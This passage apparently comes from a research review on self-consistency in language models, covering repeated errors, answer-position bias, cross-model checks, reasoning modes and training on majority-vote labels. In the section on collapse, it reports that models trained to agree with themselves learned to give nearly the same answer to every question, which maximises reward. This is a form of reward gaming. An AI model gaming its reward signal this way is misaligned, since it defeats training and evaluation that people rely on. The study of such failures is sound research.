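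Unanimity was also strong evidence of a right answer on this exam. GPT-5 was unanimous on about 962 of the older questions. Its vote was wrong on ten questions in total, so at least 99% of its unanimous answers were right. Of the about 75 questions on which its samples disagreed, it got at least 18 wrong on the first attempt. The older questions may have been in the models' training data, although the leading models scored about as well on the new test.

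### Testing the possible causes

Tan and colleagues do not establish why models repeat errors. Changing the options, the prompt or the answer key can help distinguish between the possible explanations, but taking more samples of the same prompt can't show which is correct.

#### Preference for a position

A model may favour an option because of its letter. To test for this, researchers shuffle the options and check whether the model's choice follows the letter or the content. Ding did this with 48 GPQA questions, 12 for each correct letter. He ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini 50 times per question in the original order and in each of two random orders.

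Mini's most common answer had the same content in every ordering of the options on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, regardless of which option was there, compared with 25% for an even spread. So high agreement on a letter can depend on the order of the options. These percentages cover all 48 questions, so they don't show how many of the repeated errors came from position.

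Mini's accuracy also fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. A preference for certain letters doesn't readily explain a drop. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, the preference should help about as often as it hurts. Chance may have contributed to mini's drop, because with so few questions the margins of error for its two accuracies overlap.

Answer position matters much more for some models than others. Ali (2026) found in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* that Llama-3.2-1B answered A on 81% of questions when the options were in their original order, while Gemma-2-9B was about equally accurate wherever the correct option was. Ku found no position bias in any of the eight models he tested on the LSAT. Shuffling the options changed whether GPT-5 answered correctly on only five of the 1,037 older questions.

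Ali rotated the options so that the correct one stood at each of the four letters in turn, and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right every time. If a model guesses letters with fixed probabilities $g_A$, $g_B$, $g_C$ and $g_D$, it passes with probability

$$g_A g_B g_C g_D \le \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{256}$$

A model that always guesses A never passes. Rotation therefore exposes right answers that come from a favoured letter as well as wrong ones.

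#### Misconceptions that survive a change of prompt

If an error comes from something the model learned, it should recur when somebody else asks the question in different words. The students in Ding's audit wrote their own prompts, and several often worked on the same question. Ding called a model confidently wrong on a question if at least 80% of its samples gave the same answer and at most 30% were right. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 50% of GPQA questions for at least one student, and on 28% for every student who ran the question. On two questions whose correct answer was B, all of every student's samples gave C, across more than one model.

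The 28% is less striking because an average of only 2.5 students ran each question under each condition, so "every student" often means two or three people, who may have shared code. If the students kept the options in the same order, the repeated errors could also reflect a preference for a certain position. The test is still evidence against these errors being accidents of sampling or of one particular prompt. On AIME, confident errors were often more scattered, with no single wrong number recurring.

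Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to estimate how much of this agreement a fixed preference for certain answers could produce. For each set of 50 samples with a wrong modal answer, they estimated the answer distribution from other students' samples of the same question. They then simulated sets of independent draws from that distribution and compared the plurality shares of the real sets with those of the simulated sets that also had a wrong modal answer.

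The simulated shares were 81% to 93% as large as the real ones on GPQA and 59% to 78% as large on AIME. Letting the preferences vary between students raised the simulated AIME shares above the real ones, so differences in the students' prompts could explain the shortfall. When the researchers ran five open models with one fixed prompt, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement on both benchmarks. Independent draws from a lopsided answer distribution are therefore enough to produce repeated errors, although this analysis can't show what made the distribution lopsided.

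According to *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a model that lacks a fact tends to give varying answers, while one that has learned a false fact can confidently repeat the same wrong answer across samples. Longer reasoning may also make wrong answers repeat, since Althoubi finds that it concentrates errors on fewer answers.

#### Faults in the question or the answer key

A repeated "error" may be a right answer to a question with a faulty key. Such cases are concentrated among a good model's repeated errors, because the model gives the right answer every time and is marked wrong every time. If a benchmark has 1,000 questions with 20 wrong keys, and the model repeats a real error on another 20, half of its apparent repeated errors could come from faults in the key. Ding thinks that a minority of GPQA questions are ambiguous or mislabelled. For one of them, the listed answer was B, but GPT-4.1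 and three Claude models all answered D.

Software may also reject a right answer because of its wording. Darshan and colleagues rechecked 1,214 repeated errors by LLaDA, using embeddings and a language-inference model to compare each answer with the key by meaning. Only six were correct, and a more generous check found at most 19. This method assumes the key is correct, so it can't find questions where the key is wrong. Finding those requires an expert to work through the question without seeing the listed answer.

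### Whether another model exposes the error

A misconception stored in one model's parameters may be absent from another's. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of one model's self-consistent errors were also repeated by another model. Ding's results look much less encouraging. He compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions and looked at the questions that both models got wrong:

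| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The chance figures allow for each model's overall preference for certain letters. The result for Opus is not statistically significant.

The two studies divide by different totals. Tan and colleagues divide by all of one model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that the other model answers correctly. Ding leaves out every question that either model got right. The different totals explain only part of the gap. GPT-4.1 gets about half of Ding's GPQA questions wrong, so it shared roughly 40% of all its errors with Haiku or Sonnet and 25% with Opus. Ding also didn't require either model to be unanimous, and GPQA has only three wrong options per question,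 which makes matches more likely. His questions were hard, and his sample was small.

The 9.6% figure supports using a second model to look for self-consistent errors, because the second model usually won't repeat them. Ding's figures show that agreement between two models is weaker confirmation than it would be if their errors were independent.

A second model can also expose an error without giving the right answer. Darshan and colleagues asked LLaDA and Dream the same 600 questions, and LLaDA repeated a wrong answer on 275 of them. On those 275, Dream gave at least one right answer on 27 (10%), varied wrong answers on 181 (66%) and a repeated wrong answer, though not necessarily LLaDA's, on 67 (24%). When asked for Charles Dickens's unfinished last novel, *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times and Dream gave three different wrong answers, so comparing the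 two models would have exposed the error.

#### Shared errors among many models

Larger studies also find, as Ding did, that models share errors more often than chance would produce, but they use one answer per model, so they don't measure whether a model repeats its own errors across samples. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. For 349 models on questions with up to ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after accounting for company.

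Correlated errors make it harder to find an independent check on the best models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges that choose the better of two responses. The errors of leading judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models.

Shared errors can also make a vote among models less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting provides no way to tell which one.

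#### Detecting errors with a second model

Disagreement between models can still be a useful warning. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compared a model's answers with one another and with those of similar-sized models from other companies. If $\bar{s}_{self}$ is the average similarity among the model's own answers and $\bar{s}_{cross}$ is their average similarity to the comparison models' answers, the total uncertainty is

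$$U = \underbrace{(1 - \bar{s}_{self})}_{\text{disagreement with itself}} + \underbrace{(\bar{s}_{self} - \bar{s}_{cross})}_{\text{gap between models}} = 1 - \bar{s}_{cross}$$

If a model's answers had a similarity of 0.95 to each other but 0.30 to other models' answers, its uncertainty would be 0.05 based on its own samples and 0.70 in total. Across five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and ten tasks, total uncertainty ranked answers better than self-agreement did with the same number of samples. The gap between models separated right from wrong answers best when self-agreement was highest. Among the 5% of answers with the highest self-agreement, the gap was significantly larger for wrong answers than for right ones.

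*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) gives the first model's answer to a second model and measures how improbable the tokens are under the second model, which doesn't have to generate its own answer. On MMLU, this score detected errors better than the first model's entropy for 12 of 15 model pairs.

Tan and colleagues found that all four types of detection method they tested performed poorly on self-consistent errors, and they proposed a *cross-model probe* as a remedy. A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is right from a model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. An ordinary probe uses only the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. A cross-model probe also uses those of a second model, the verifier, as it processes the same answer. If the verifier isn't prone to the same error, its hidden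 states may contain signs of the error that the first model's lack.

Tan and colleagues report that this method significantly improved the detection of self-consistent errors in three model families. It needs graded answers for training and access to both models' hidden states, which commercial services generally don't provide. It may also miss a falsehood that both models have learned. For such errors, *When the Wrong Key Wins* describes comparison with external evidence as the most direct test.

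## How reasoning and training change agreement

The Qwen3 models allow a relatively clean test of whether reasoning itself makes errors repeat, because a setting in their prompt template turns reasoning on or off without changing the weights (the trained parameters). Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't show this, because the two usually differ in size, training data and much else.

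### The same weights with reasoning on and off

In September 2026, Althoubi used this setting to compare Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with themselves. Each model answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks eight times with reasoning and eight times without, at temperature 0.6. MATH-500, AIME and AMC are mathematics problems with open-ended answers, GPQA-Diamond has four options per question, and MMLU-Pro has up to ten. These are the values of wrong-answer collision (w), the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match:

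| | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

Collision rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. If reasoning made no difference, ten independent comparisons would all show a rise about once in a thousand tries. But these ten come from only two sets of weights, so they are not fully independent, and four of the 95% intervals include zero.

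The comparison also has a selection problem, because collision can be measured only on questions with at least two wrong answers, and reasoning changes which questions those are. On MATH-500, the 8B model had 117 such questions without reasoning and only 25 with it. Those 25 may be questions that tend to produce one particular mistake. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. On the 21 such questions for the 8B model on MATH-500, w rose from 0.374 without reasoning to 0.457 with it. It rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions, by a median of 0.124. Only three of the nine intervals exclude zero, all of them on multiple-choice questions, so the evidence for an increase rests mostly on the consistent direction.

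Reasoning also reduced the number of distinct answers the 8B model gave across MATH-500, from 522 to 339. This drop does not by itself show that the model's errors became less scattered, because the number of wrong samples also fell, from about 620 to about 170 out of 4,000. Fewer wrong samples would contain fewer distinct answers even if the errors were as scattered as before.

This objection doesn't apply to the multiple-choice results, since the models used every available option in both modes and only the spread of answers changed. Althoubi argues that a preference for certain letters can't explain the change either, because the weights and questions were the same. That is plausible, but reasoning might strengthen or weaken such a preference, and only shuffling the options would rule this out.

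Results from four other models give some support. On MATH-500, Althoubi predicted in advance that w would be above 0.45 for reasoning models and below it for the rest. Two Olmo-3-Think models and two Gemma-3 models, which have no reasoning mode, all fell on the predicted side, as did the Qwen3 models. The pattern was less clear on GPQA-Diamond, where Gemma-3-27B had a higher w than either Olmo model.

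### Why voting did not suffer overall

Concentrated errors ought to make voting less useful, and the raw gains on MATH-500 seem to confirm this:

| | One sample | Vote of eight | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, off | 84.4% | 89.4% | 5.0 | 32% |
| 8B, on | 94.8% | 96.4% | 1.6 | 31% |
| 32B, off | 85.4% | 89.8% | 4.4 | 30% |
| 32B, on | 95.8% | 97.0% | 1.2 | 29% |

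Voting added three to four times as many points with reasoning off as with it on, but there were also about three times as many errors to correct, so the gain as a share of errors was nearly the same. In an earlier version of the paper, Althoubi treated the difference in raw gains as a real effect, but withdrew that claim after adjusting for the number of errors.

Voting gave a wrong answer at most 0.2% of the time on questions where most samples were right, so any harm from concentrated errors had to come from questions where fewer than half were right. Reasoning reduced the average share of those questions across the ten comparisons from 36.9% to 13.6%. The smallest drop was on GPQA-Diamond at 8B (from 47.0% to 33.9%) and the largest was on AMC at 32B (from 31.4% to 4.8%). Unlike the collision results, all ten drops are statistically significant on their own.

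Voting seemed to work less well with reasoning on questions that most samples got wrong. When at least one sample but only a minority were right, the 8B model's vote was right 6.7% of the time with reasoning and 13.0% without. For the 32B model, the figures were 14.9% and 20.1%. Reasoning left few such questions, because reasoning models seldom get only a minority of samples right, and the difference across all eight models was not statistically significant. However, concentrated errors should produce this effect.

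Turning on reasoning did not make agreement better at picking out the errors that remained. These are the AUROCs of agreement (higher is better):

| | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.952 | 0.918 | 0.956 | 0.939 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.735 | 0.742 | 0.772 | 0.773 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.852 | 0.723 | 0.868 | 0.771 |

The loss is clear on MMLU-Pro and small or absent elsewhere. Turning on reasoning raises both accuracy and agreement, but it does not make high agreement a better guide to which answers are wrong.

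### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

*The Hot Mess of AI*, published in January 2026, seems to point the other way. Hägele and colleagues drew at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, then split each model's error into bias and variance. They call the share that comes from variance *error-incoherence*:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

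The sums are over the questions. A value of 0 means the model always makes the same errors, and a value of 1 means all the error comes from inconsistency. On one safety question about being disconnected, for example, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options in almost every sample.

The researchers sorted questions by how long the models reasoned about them. The variance share rose with reasoning length on multiple-choice questions, safety questions and SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks for agents. But models reason longest about hard questions, so this comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

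To hold difficulty constant, they split each question's samples at their median length. The longer half had a clearly higher variance share, although its accuracy was about the same. Splitting SWE-bench runs by number of actions gave a similar result. This is better evidence, but it doesn't show that length causes inconsistency, because a model that is uncertain of the answer may both write more and vary more.

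The researchers also changed the amount of reasoning directly, using the budget settings that companies offer. Larger budgets raised accuracy and slightly *lowered* the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4. The effect was much smaller than the effect of natural variation in length.

Larger Qwen3 models had a smaller variance share on easy MMLU questions, but the share stayed level or rose with size on the hardest questions. The decrease on easy questions fits Tan and colleagues' finding that inconsistent errors disappear first as models get larger.

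### How both results can hold

Collision and the variance share measure different things, and both can rise at once. When each sample is a single answer, the bias–variance identity gives a variance of 1 − A and an error of 2(1 − p). For one question, the variance share is therefore

$$\frac{1-A}{2(1-p)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + p - (1-p)w\right]$$

It falls as w rises, but it also rises with accuracy. Suppose that turning on reasoning raises both p and w on a question:

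| | p | w | A | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Reasoning on | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

In these invented figures, wrong answers now match each other more often, but variance also makes up a larger share of the error. This is because the model is right more often, so more of its remaining error comes from switching between right and wrong answers. Althoubi would report that the errors became more concentrated, while Hägele and colleagues would report that they became more incoherent.

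But the difference in measures can't explain everything. The longer and shorter halves of the samples had nearly the same accuracy, and at a fixed p, a higher variance share means a lower w. So chains that ran long for their question seem to have had more scattered errors, whereas switching reasoning on made errors less scattered.

The on/off test shows the effect of making a model reason, while the split by length describes longer chains that nobody asked for. Reasoning could usually bring a model's answers together, with the longest chains coming from the cases where it failed to do so. The budget experiment is closer to Althoubi's because the researchers set the amount of reasoning, and it found the same direction of effect. If accuracy rises on a question while the variance share falls, the formula requires w to rise.

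That inference is loose, because the main results for Sonnet 4 and the OpenAI models use the probabilities the models stated for every option, not single answers. The researchers split the error on a logarithmic scale, and they report the same overall pattern with single answers and with squared error.

The two studies also repeated their questions differently. Althoubi sampled one unchanged prompt, while for GPQA and MMLU, Hägele and colleagues used ten prompts per question, each with a different random set of example questions, and drew three samples from each. The variance they measured therefore comes from the choice of examples as well as from ordinary sampling. If certain examples led a model both to write more and to choose a different answer, the longer half of the samples would look less consistent for that reason alone. Measuring agreement among the three samples from each prompt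 would separate the two sources. The changing examples can't fully explain the link between length and inconsistency, because it also appeared in the programming and safety tests, which repeated the same prompt.

More reasoning does not always make a model's answers more consistent. Althoubi cites an earlier experiment in which forcing a model to keep reasoning past its natural stopping point made its answers more varied and less accurate.

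### Training a model to agree with itself

Reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Software normally decides what counts as success by comparing each answer with an answer key. To do without a key, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded agreement with the model's own majority answer. Each round has five steps:

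1. The model answers each question in a small batch many times. Most of their experiments used 16 questions and 32 samples of each.
2. Software extracts the final answers and takes the most frequent one as the label.
3. Every chain that ends in this answer gets a reward of 1, and every other chain gets 0.
4. The software subtracts the question's average reward from each chain's reward.
5. Training makes chains with a positive result more probable and chains with a negative result less probable. The next round samples from the updated model.

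Suppose a model answered Henry's problem with 40 six times, 25 three times and 45 once. The correct answer is 25, but 40 wins the vote and becomes the label. The average reward is 0.6, so each chain that ends in 40 gets +0.4, and each of the other four gets −0.6, including the three correct ones. The model becomes more likely to ignore the last 15 miles, and 40 becomes more likely to win the next vote.

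A simple calculation shows where this leads. Say that a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and that each round of training doubles the odds of the most common answer while the other two keep their relative sizes:

| Rounds | A | Accuracy if the 0.40 answer is right | Accuracy if the 0.35 answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
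| 2 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.03 |

Agreement rises identically in both cases, so A can't be used to tell whether training is helping. Once every sample agrees, all the rewards are equal, so step 4 reduces them to zero and the question no longer contributes to training. If the agreed answer is wrong, the model keeps giving it unless training on other questions changes it.

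Drawing more samples in step 1 doesn't help, because a larger vote is just more likely to pick the model's most common answer. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive an upper limit on how often the vote is right for questions with two possible answers. If the model is right 30% of the time, the vote produces the right label at most 8% of the time with 32 samples and at most 0.6% with 64.

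### From improvement to collapse

Despite this, training on majority votes often works well at first. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on competition problems it had not trained on. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. With two of the training sets, it matched a copy trained on the correct answers.

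On the third set, DAPO, which is harder, accuracy on the test problems peaked after about 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed while the reward rose sharply. The collapsed model wrote essentially random tokens, followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. Giving the same answer to every question earns the highest possible reward because all the samples for a question then agree. The same collapse happened on one of the easier sets when training ran longer.

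In November 2026, Wang and colleagues reported a collapse in which the votes were wrong from the beginning. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 without using the answers. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 0.8% to zero, but the model became almost perfectly consistent. The average share of samples that gave the modal answer approached one, though hardly any of the modal answers were correct.

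They also trained other models on the same problems with ordinary majority-vote rewards:

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.3% | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.8% | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.1% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 8.0% | 15.2% |

The models with the lowest starting accuracy collapsed and the two with the highest improved, as expected if the outcome depends on how often the majority is right. The middle row is weak evidence because 3.3% of 30 problems is one problem. Llama also collapsed on mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro after starting at 43.5%, so a model can collapse even when its starting accuracy isn't low.

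A collapsed model would pass almost any test of agreement. A rule such as "accept an answer if 80% of samples match", chosen by checking the original model's answers against an answer key, would accept nearly all of the collapsed model's answers.

#### Attempts to prevent it

Wang and colleagues propose a version of the training that updates more cautiously on questions where the vote is divided. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. But as they acknowledge, it can't recognise a wrong majority. It treats a lopsided vote as equally reliable whether the answer is right or wrong. The method collapsed on AIME 2025 with the same two models.

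The method also stores the reasoning chains for a question the first time all the samples agree. If the model's majority answer later changes, the method pulls the model back towards those chains. This raised Llama's final accuracy on MATH-500 from 56.3% to 58.4%. The same mechanism would also preserve a wrong answer if all the samples agreed on it.

Shafayat and colleagues tested simpler remedies. Stopping early worked well because accuracy peaked at about the same point on every test set, and they needed correct answers for only 1% of the DAPO problems to find that point. Training only on the third of the problems with the highest initial agreement also prevented collapse over three passes through the data, and it needed no correct answers. Agreement was useful because it identified problems that the original model could mostly solve.

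Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They attribute this to the model quickly becoming unanimous on so few problems, after which it receives no training signal. The AIME 2025 result shows that a small problem set isn't enough on its own to prevent collapse. Shafayat and colleagues used a larger model that specialised in mathematics, so its early majority answers were probably right more often.

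### Why wrong majorities may cancel out

In one earlier experiment, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority votes raised the accuracy of its majority answers on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. This gain doesn't fit the doubling example, which treats each question in isolation. Under that assumption, training on the votes can only strengthen the model's existing preferences, so it should never make the majority answers more accurate.

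Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at whole batches. Training adds up the adjustments from all the questions in a batch and updates the shared parameters once. In the Qwen3 models they measured, with 64 to 128 questions per batch, a question's own adjustment accounted for less than 0.4% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the rest came from other questions. They examined 76 questions from one training batch that had a wrong majority answer, and estimated that the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

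Whether wrong labels do harm then depends on how their effects add up. Let $G_{\text{true}}$ be the update from verified answers and $G_{\text{vote}}$ the update from majority votes on the same samples. Then

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{true}} + E_\perp$$

β is the part of the useful update that is missing when the labels come from votes, and losing it mostly has the same effect as taking a smaller training step. $E_\perp$ is the part that points in an unrelated direction. If wrong labels push the parameters in unrelated directions, the sum of those pushes grows only with the square root of the batch size. Updates from correct labels share a common component, so in a large batch their sum grows in proportion to the batch size.

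Let R be the length of $E_\perp$ divided by the length of $G_{\text{true}}$. If a fraction ε of the B questions have wrong labels, and a wrong label's unrelated push is typically as large as a correct adjustment, then

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\rho_e}{1 + (B-1)\rho_g}$$

where $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ are the average cosines between pairs of errors and between pairs of correct adjustments. With 30% wrong labels and $\rho_g$ = 0.02, R would be:

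| Questions per batch | Errors unrelated ($\rho_e$ = 0) | Errors share a direction ($\rho_e$ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 2,560 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

Unrelated errors fade as the batch grows, but shared ones level off at 0.30 however large it gets.

The measurements fit the first column. Before training, the average cosine for Qwen3-4B-Base was 0.022 between correct adjustments on questions with a right majority. Between the errors from majority votes it was at most 0.0004, about what random rewards would produce. Across five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the estimated cosine between the expected vote-based update and the expected verified one was 1.00 to 1.01, which means the same direction within the margin of error. (Estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling noise.)

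Wilson and colleagues then corrupted correct labels on purpose, either at random or by a rule that marked the longest right responses wrong and the shortest wrong ones right. These are the resulting cosines with the verified update for Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

| Labels changed | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| about 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| about 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Making labels wrong at random did not reverse the direction, but making the same number wrong by a shared rule eventually did. This is strong evidence that the pattern of errors can matter more than their number.

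#### The conditions

The argument holds only if wrong majorities are specific to their questions. Wilson and colleagues expect it to fail where the same misconception affects many questions. The collapsed model that gave the same answer to every question is an extreme case of a shared error.

It also requires batches large enough for the shared signal to outweigh the noise. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this began at roughly 40 to 50 questions. Wilson and colleagues used 256 per step. The DAPO run that collapsed used 16, but with a different model, whose threshold may differ.

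Training on majority answers requires varied questions and a model that is often right. The AIME 2025 run met neither condition. It repeated the same 30 problems up to 240 times, and so few of the majority answers were correct that they provided almost no useful signal to outweigh the errors.

The source of the labels also matters, but the evidence conflicts on whether they should come from the original model or the current one. Wilson and colleagues relabelled one batch late in training with the majority answers of the original, untrained model. These labels were nearly as accurate as the current model's (correct on 33% of questions, against 35%), but they produced only 63% of the useful update, compared with 98% for the current labels. Wilson and colleagues therefore favour labels from the current model. Shafayat and colleagues found that labels from the original model made training more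 stable and gave similar accuracy. Both can be right, because the first result concerns progress in a single update and the second concerns a long run. Fixed labels may slow learning, but they can't pick up mistakes the model develops during training.

The evidence is least certain for long runs. Over nine consecutive steps, the errors from votes accumulated slightly faster than a random walk, which suggests that they were slightly correlated. The full training runs lasted only 26 steps, or about 6,700 questions. Accuracy on DAPO peaked after roughly 6,400 to 9,600 questions and many more updates, so the 26-step runs may have ended before a collapse could begin.

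Even in these short runs, training on verified answers worked better than training on votes. After 20 steps, training on votes had raised single-sample accuracy on MATH-500 by 23.7 percentage points, close to the 26.2 points from verified answers. But the accuracy of the vote over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with training on votes, compared with 84.5% with verified answers. Training on votes mainly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting.

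Agreement can also rise when the rewards come from verified answers. In one such run, the average plurality share on the training problems grew from 0.38 to 0.55 over 26 steps. The most common answer was right on 34% of the problems at the first step and 37% at the last, with no steady improvement in between. The problems changed from step to step, so small differences mean little, but agreement clearly rose much more than the accuracy of the most common answer.

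## Using agreement to vote, stop sampling or abstain

A majority vote over many samples nearly always returns the model's most common answer, so it raises accuracy on questions where that answer is correct and lowers it on questions where it is wrong. Whether voting improves overall accuracy depends on how many questions of each kind there are and how much accuracy changes on them.

### Why voting can hurt most questions and still raise the average

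Bahuguna's *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tests voting on all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, using two small models without reasoning training. Each model answered every question 64 times at temperature 0.7. Voting "backfires" on a question if a vote over 64 samples is less likely to be right than a single sample.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
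| 95% interval | 49.5–63.6% | 59.1–71.7% |
| Average accuracy of one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy of the vote | 36.9% | 31.3% |

Voting can raise average accuracy because the gains are larger than the losses. When the most common answer is wrong, voting lowers accuracy from p to 0, and since p must be below 0.5, the loss is under 50 points. When the most common answer is right, voting raises accuracy from p to 1. With four options, p can be as low as about 0.25, so the gain can approach 75 points. The largest changes in the study fit these limits, with losses of 47 and 46 points and gains of 66 and 70.

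Suppose a model is right 20% of the time on each of 60 questions and 60% of the time on each of another 40, and its most common answer is right only on the 40. Voting over many samples raises its average accuracy from 36% to 40%, but lowers its accuracy on 60 of the 100 questions.

The backfire rate is therefore roughly the share of questions where the modal answer is wrong, excluding those the model never gets right, since their accuracy can't fall. The vote was wrong on 63% of questions for Qwen and 69% for Llama, so most of the headline result reflects how hard GPQA is for these models. A fall in accuracy from 2% to 0 counts the same as a fall of 47 points. The result is a good reason to distrust a small model's vote on a hard question, but it doesn't mean that single samples would do better overall.

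The rise in the average is also uncertain. Bahuguna used 47 of the questions to form the hypotheses and the other 151 to test them. On those 151, Qwen scored 31.8% with or without voting.

Votes over a few samples can also be wrong by chance. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five-sample votes with greedy answers for Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, each at normal precision and compressed to 4 bits. On 200 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks, the vote corrected a wrong greedy answer on 4% to 12.5% of questions and replaced a correct one with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5%. Voting was more accurate in seven of the eight comparisons, by 1.5 to 7 percentage points, but 3 points less accurate for the compressed Qwen on MATH-500.

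In 80% to 90% of the cases where voting did harm, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. The votes in these cases were scattered and the margins small, unlike errors with a large majority, which more samples would only confirm. Yang and colleagues doubt that more samples would help, because the right answer was already among the five in 42% to 67% of the harmful cases. But more samples would help wherever the right answer is the one the model gives most often, and five samples are too few to show whether it is.

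### Gates that decide when to vote

If voting helps on some questions and hurts on others, one remedy is a gate that distinguishes between them. Bahuguna tested a gate that starts with eight samples. If at least 75% of them agree, it returns their most common answer. Otherwise, it votes over 64 samples.

With the gate, Qwen scored 36.8% and Llama 31.2%, each about 0.1 points below plain voting. The gate used an average of 40 samples per question for Qwen and 46 for Llama, instead of 64, but a plain vote over 32 samples scored within a point of it. Bahuguna tried 22 combinations of threshold and initial sample count (four or eight), and none was meaningfully better than plain voting.

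Someone who knew the answers could have done much better by choosing, for each question, between one sample and a vote over 64. That would have scored 46.2% for Qwen and 41.0% for Llama. On the 151 test questions, the gate recovered an estimated 0.8% of the possible improvement over plain voting for Qwen (95% interval −89% to 68%) and −1.6% for Llama (−93% to 74%). The study therefore found no benefit from the gate, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a substantial one.

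Bahuguna does not explain why the gate fails. The design is partly responsible, because both branches estimate the modal answer. If that answer is wrong, it makes little difference whether it comes from agreement among six of eight samples or from a vote over 64. A gate could beat voting only by using a single sample on these questions, and that sample would still be wrong more often than right, so declining to answer would usually be more useful.

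Agreement was also a poor guide to correctness for these two models. These are the shares of questions on which the modal answer was right:

| Plurality share | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 52.5% | 28.6% |

Llama's single samples were barely more accurate than guessing among four options, so agreement had little knowledge to reflect. Its top group also contains only 35 questions. Bahuguna tried to repeat the test with three reasoning models but couldn't get comparable data within the budget. The result may not hold for those models, since Del and colleagues found that agreement ranked reasoning models' answers fairly well on the same benchmark.

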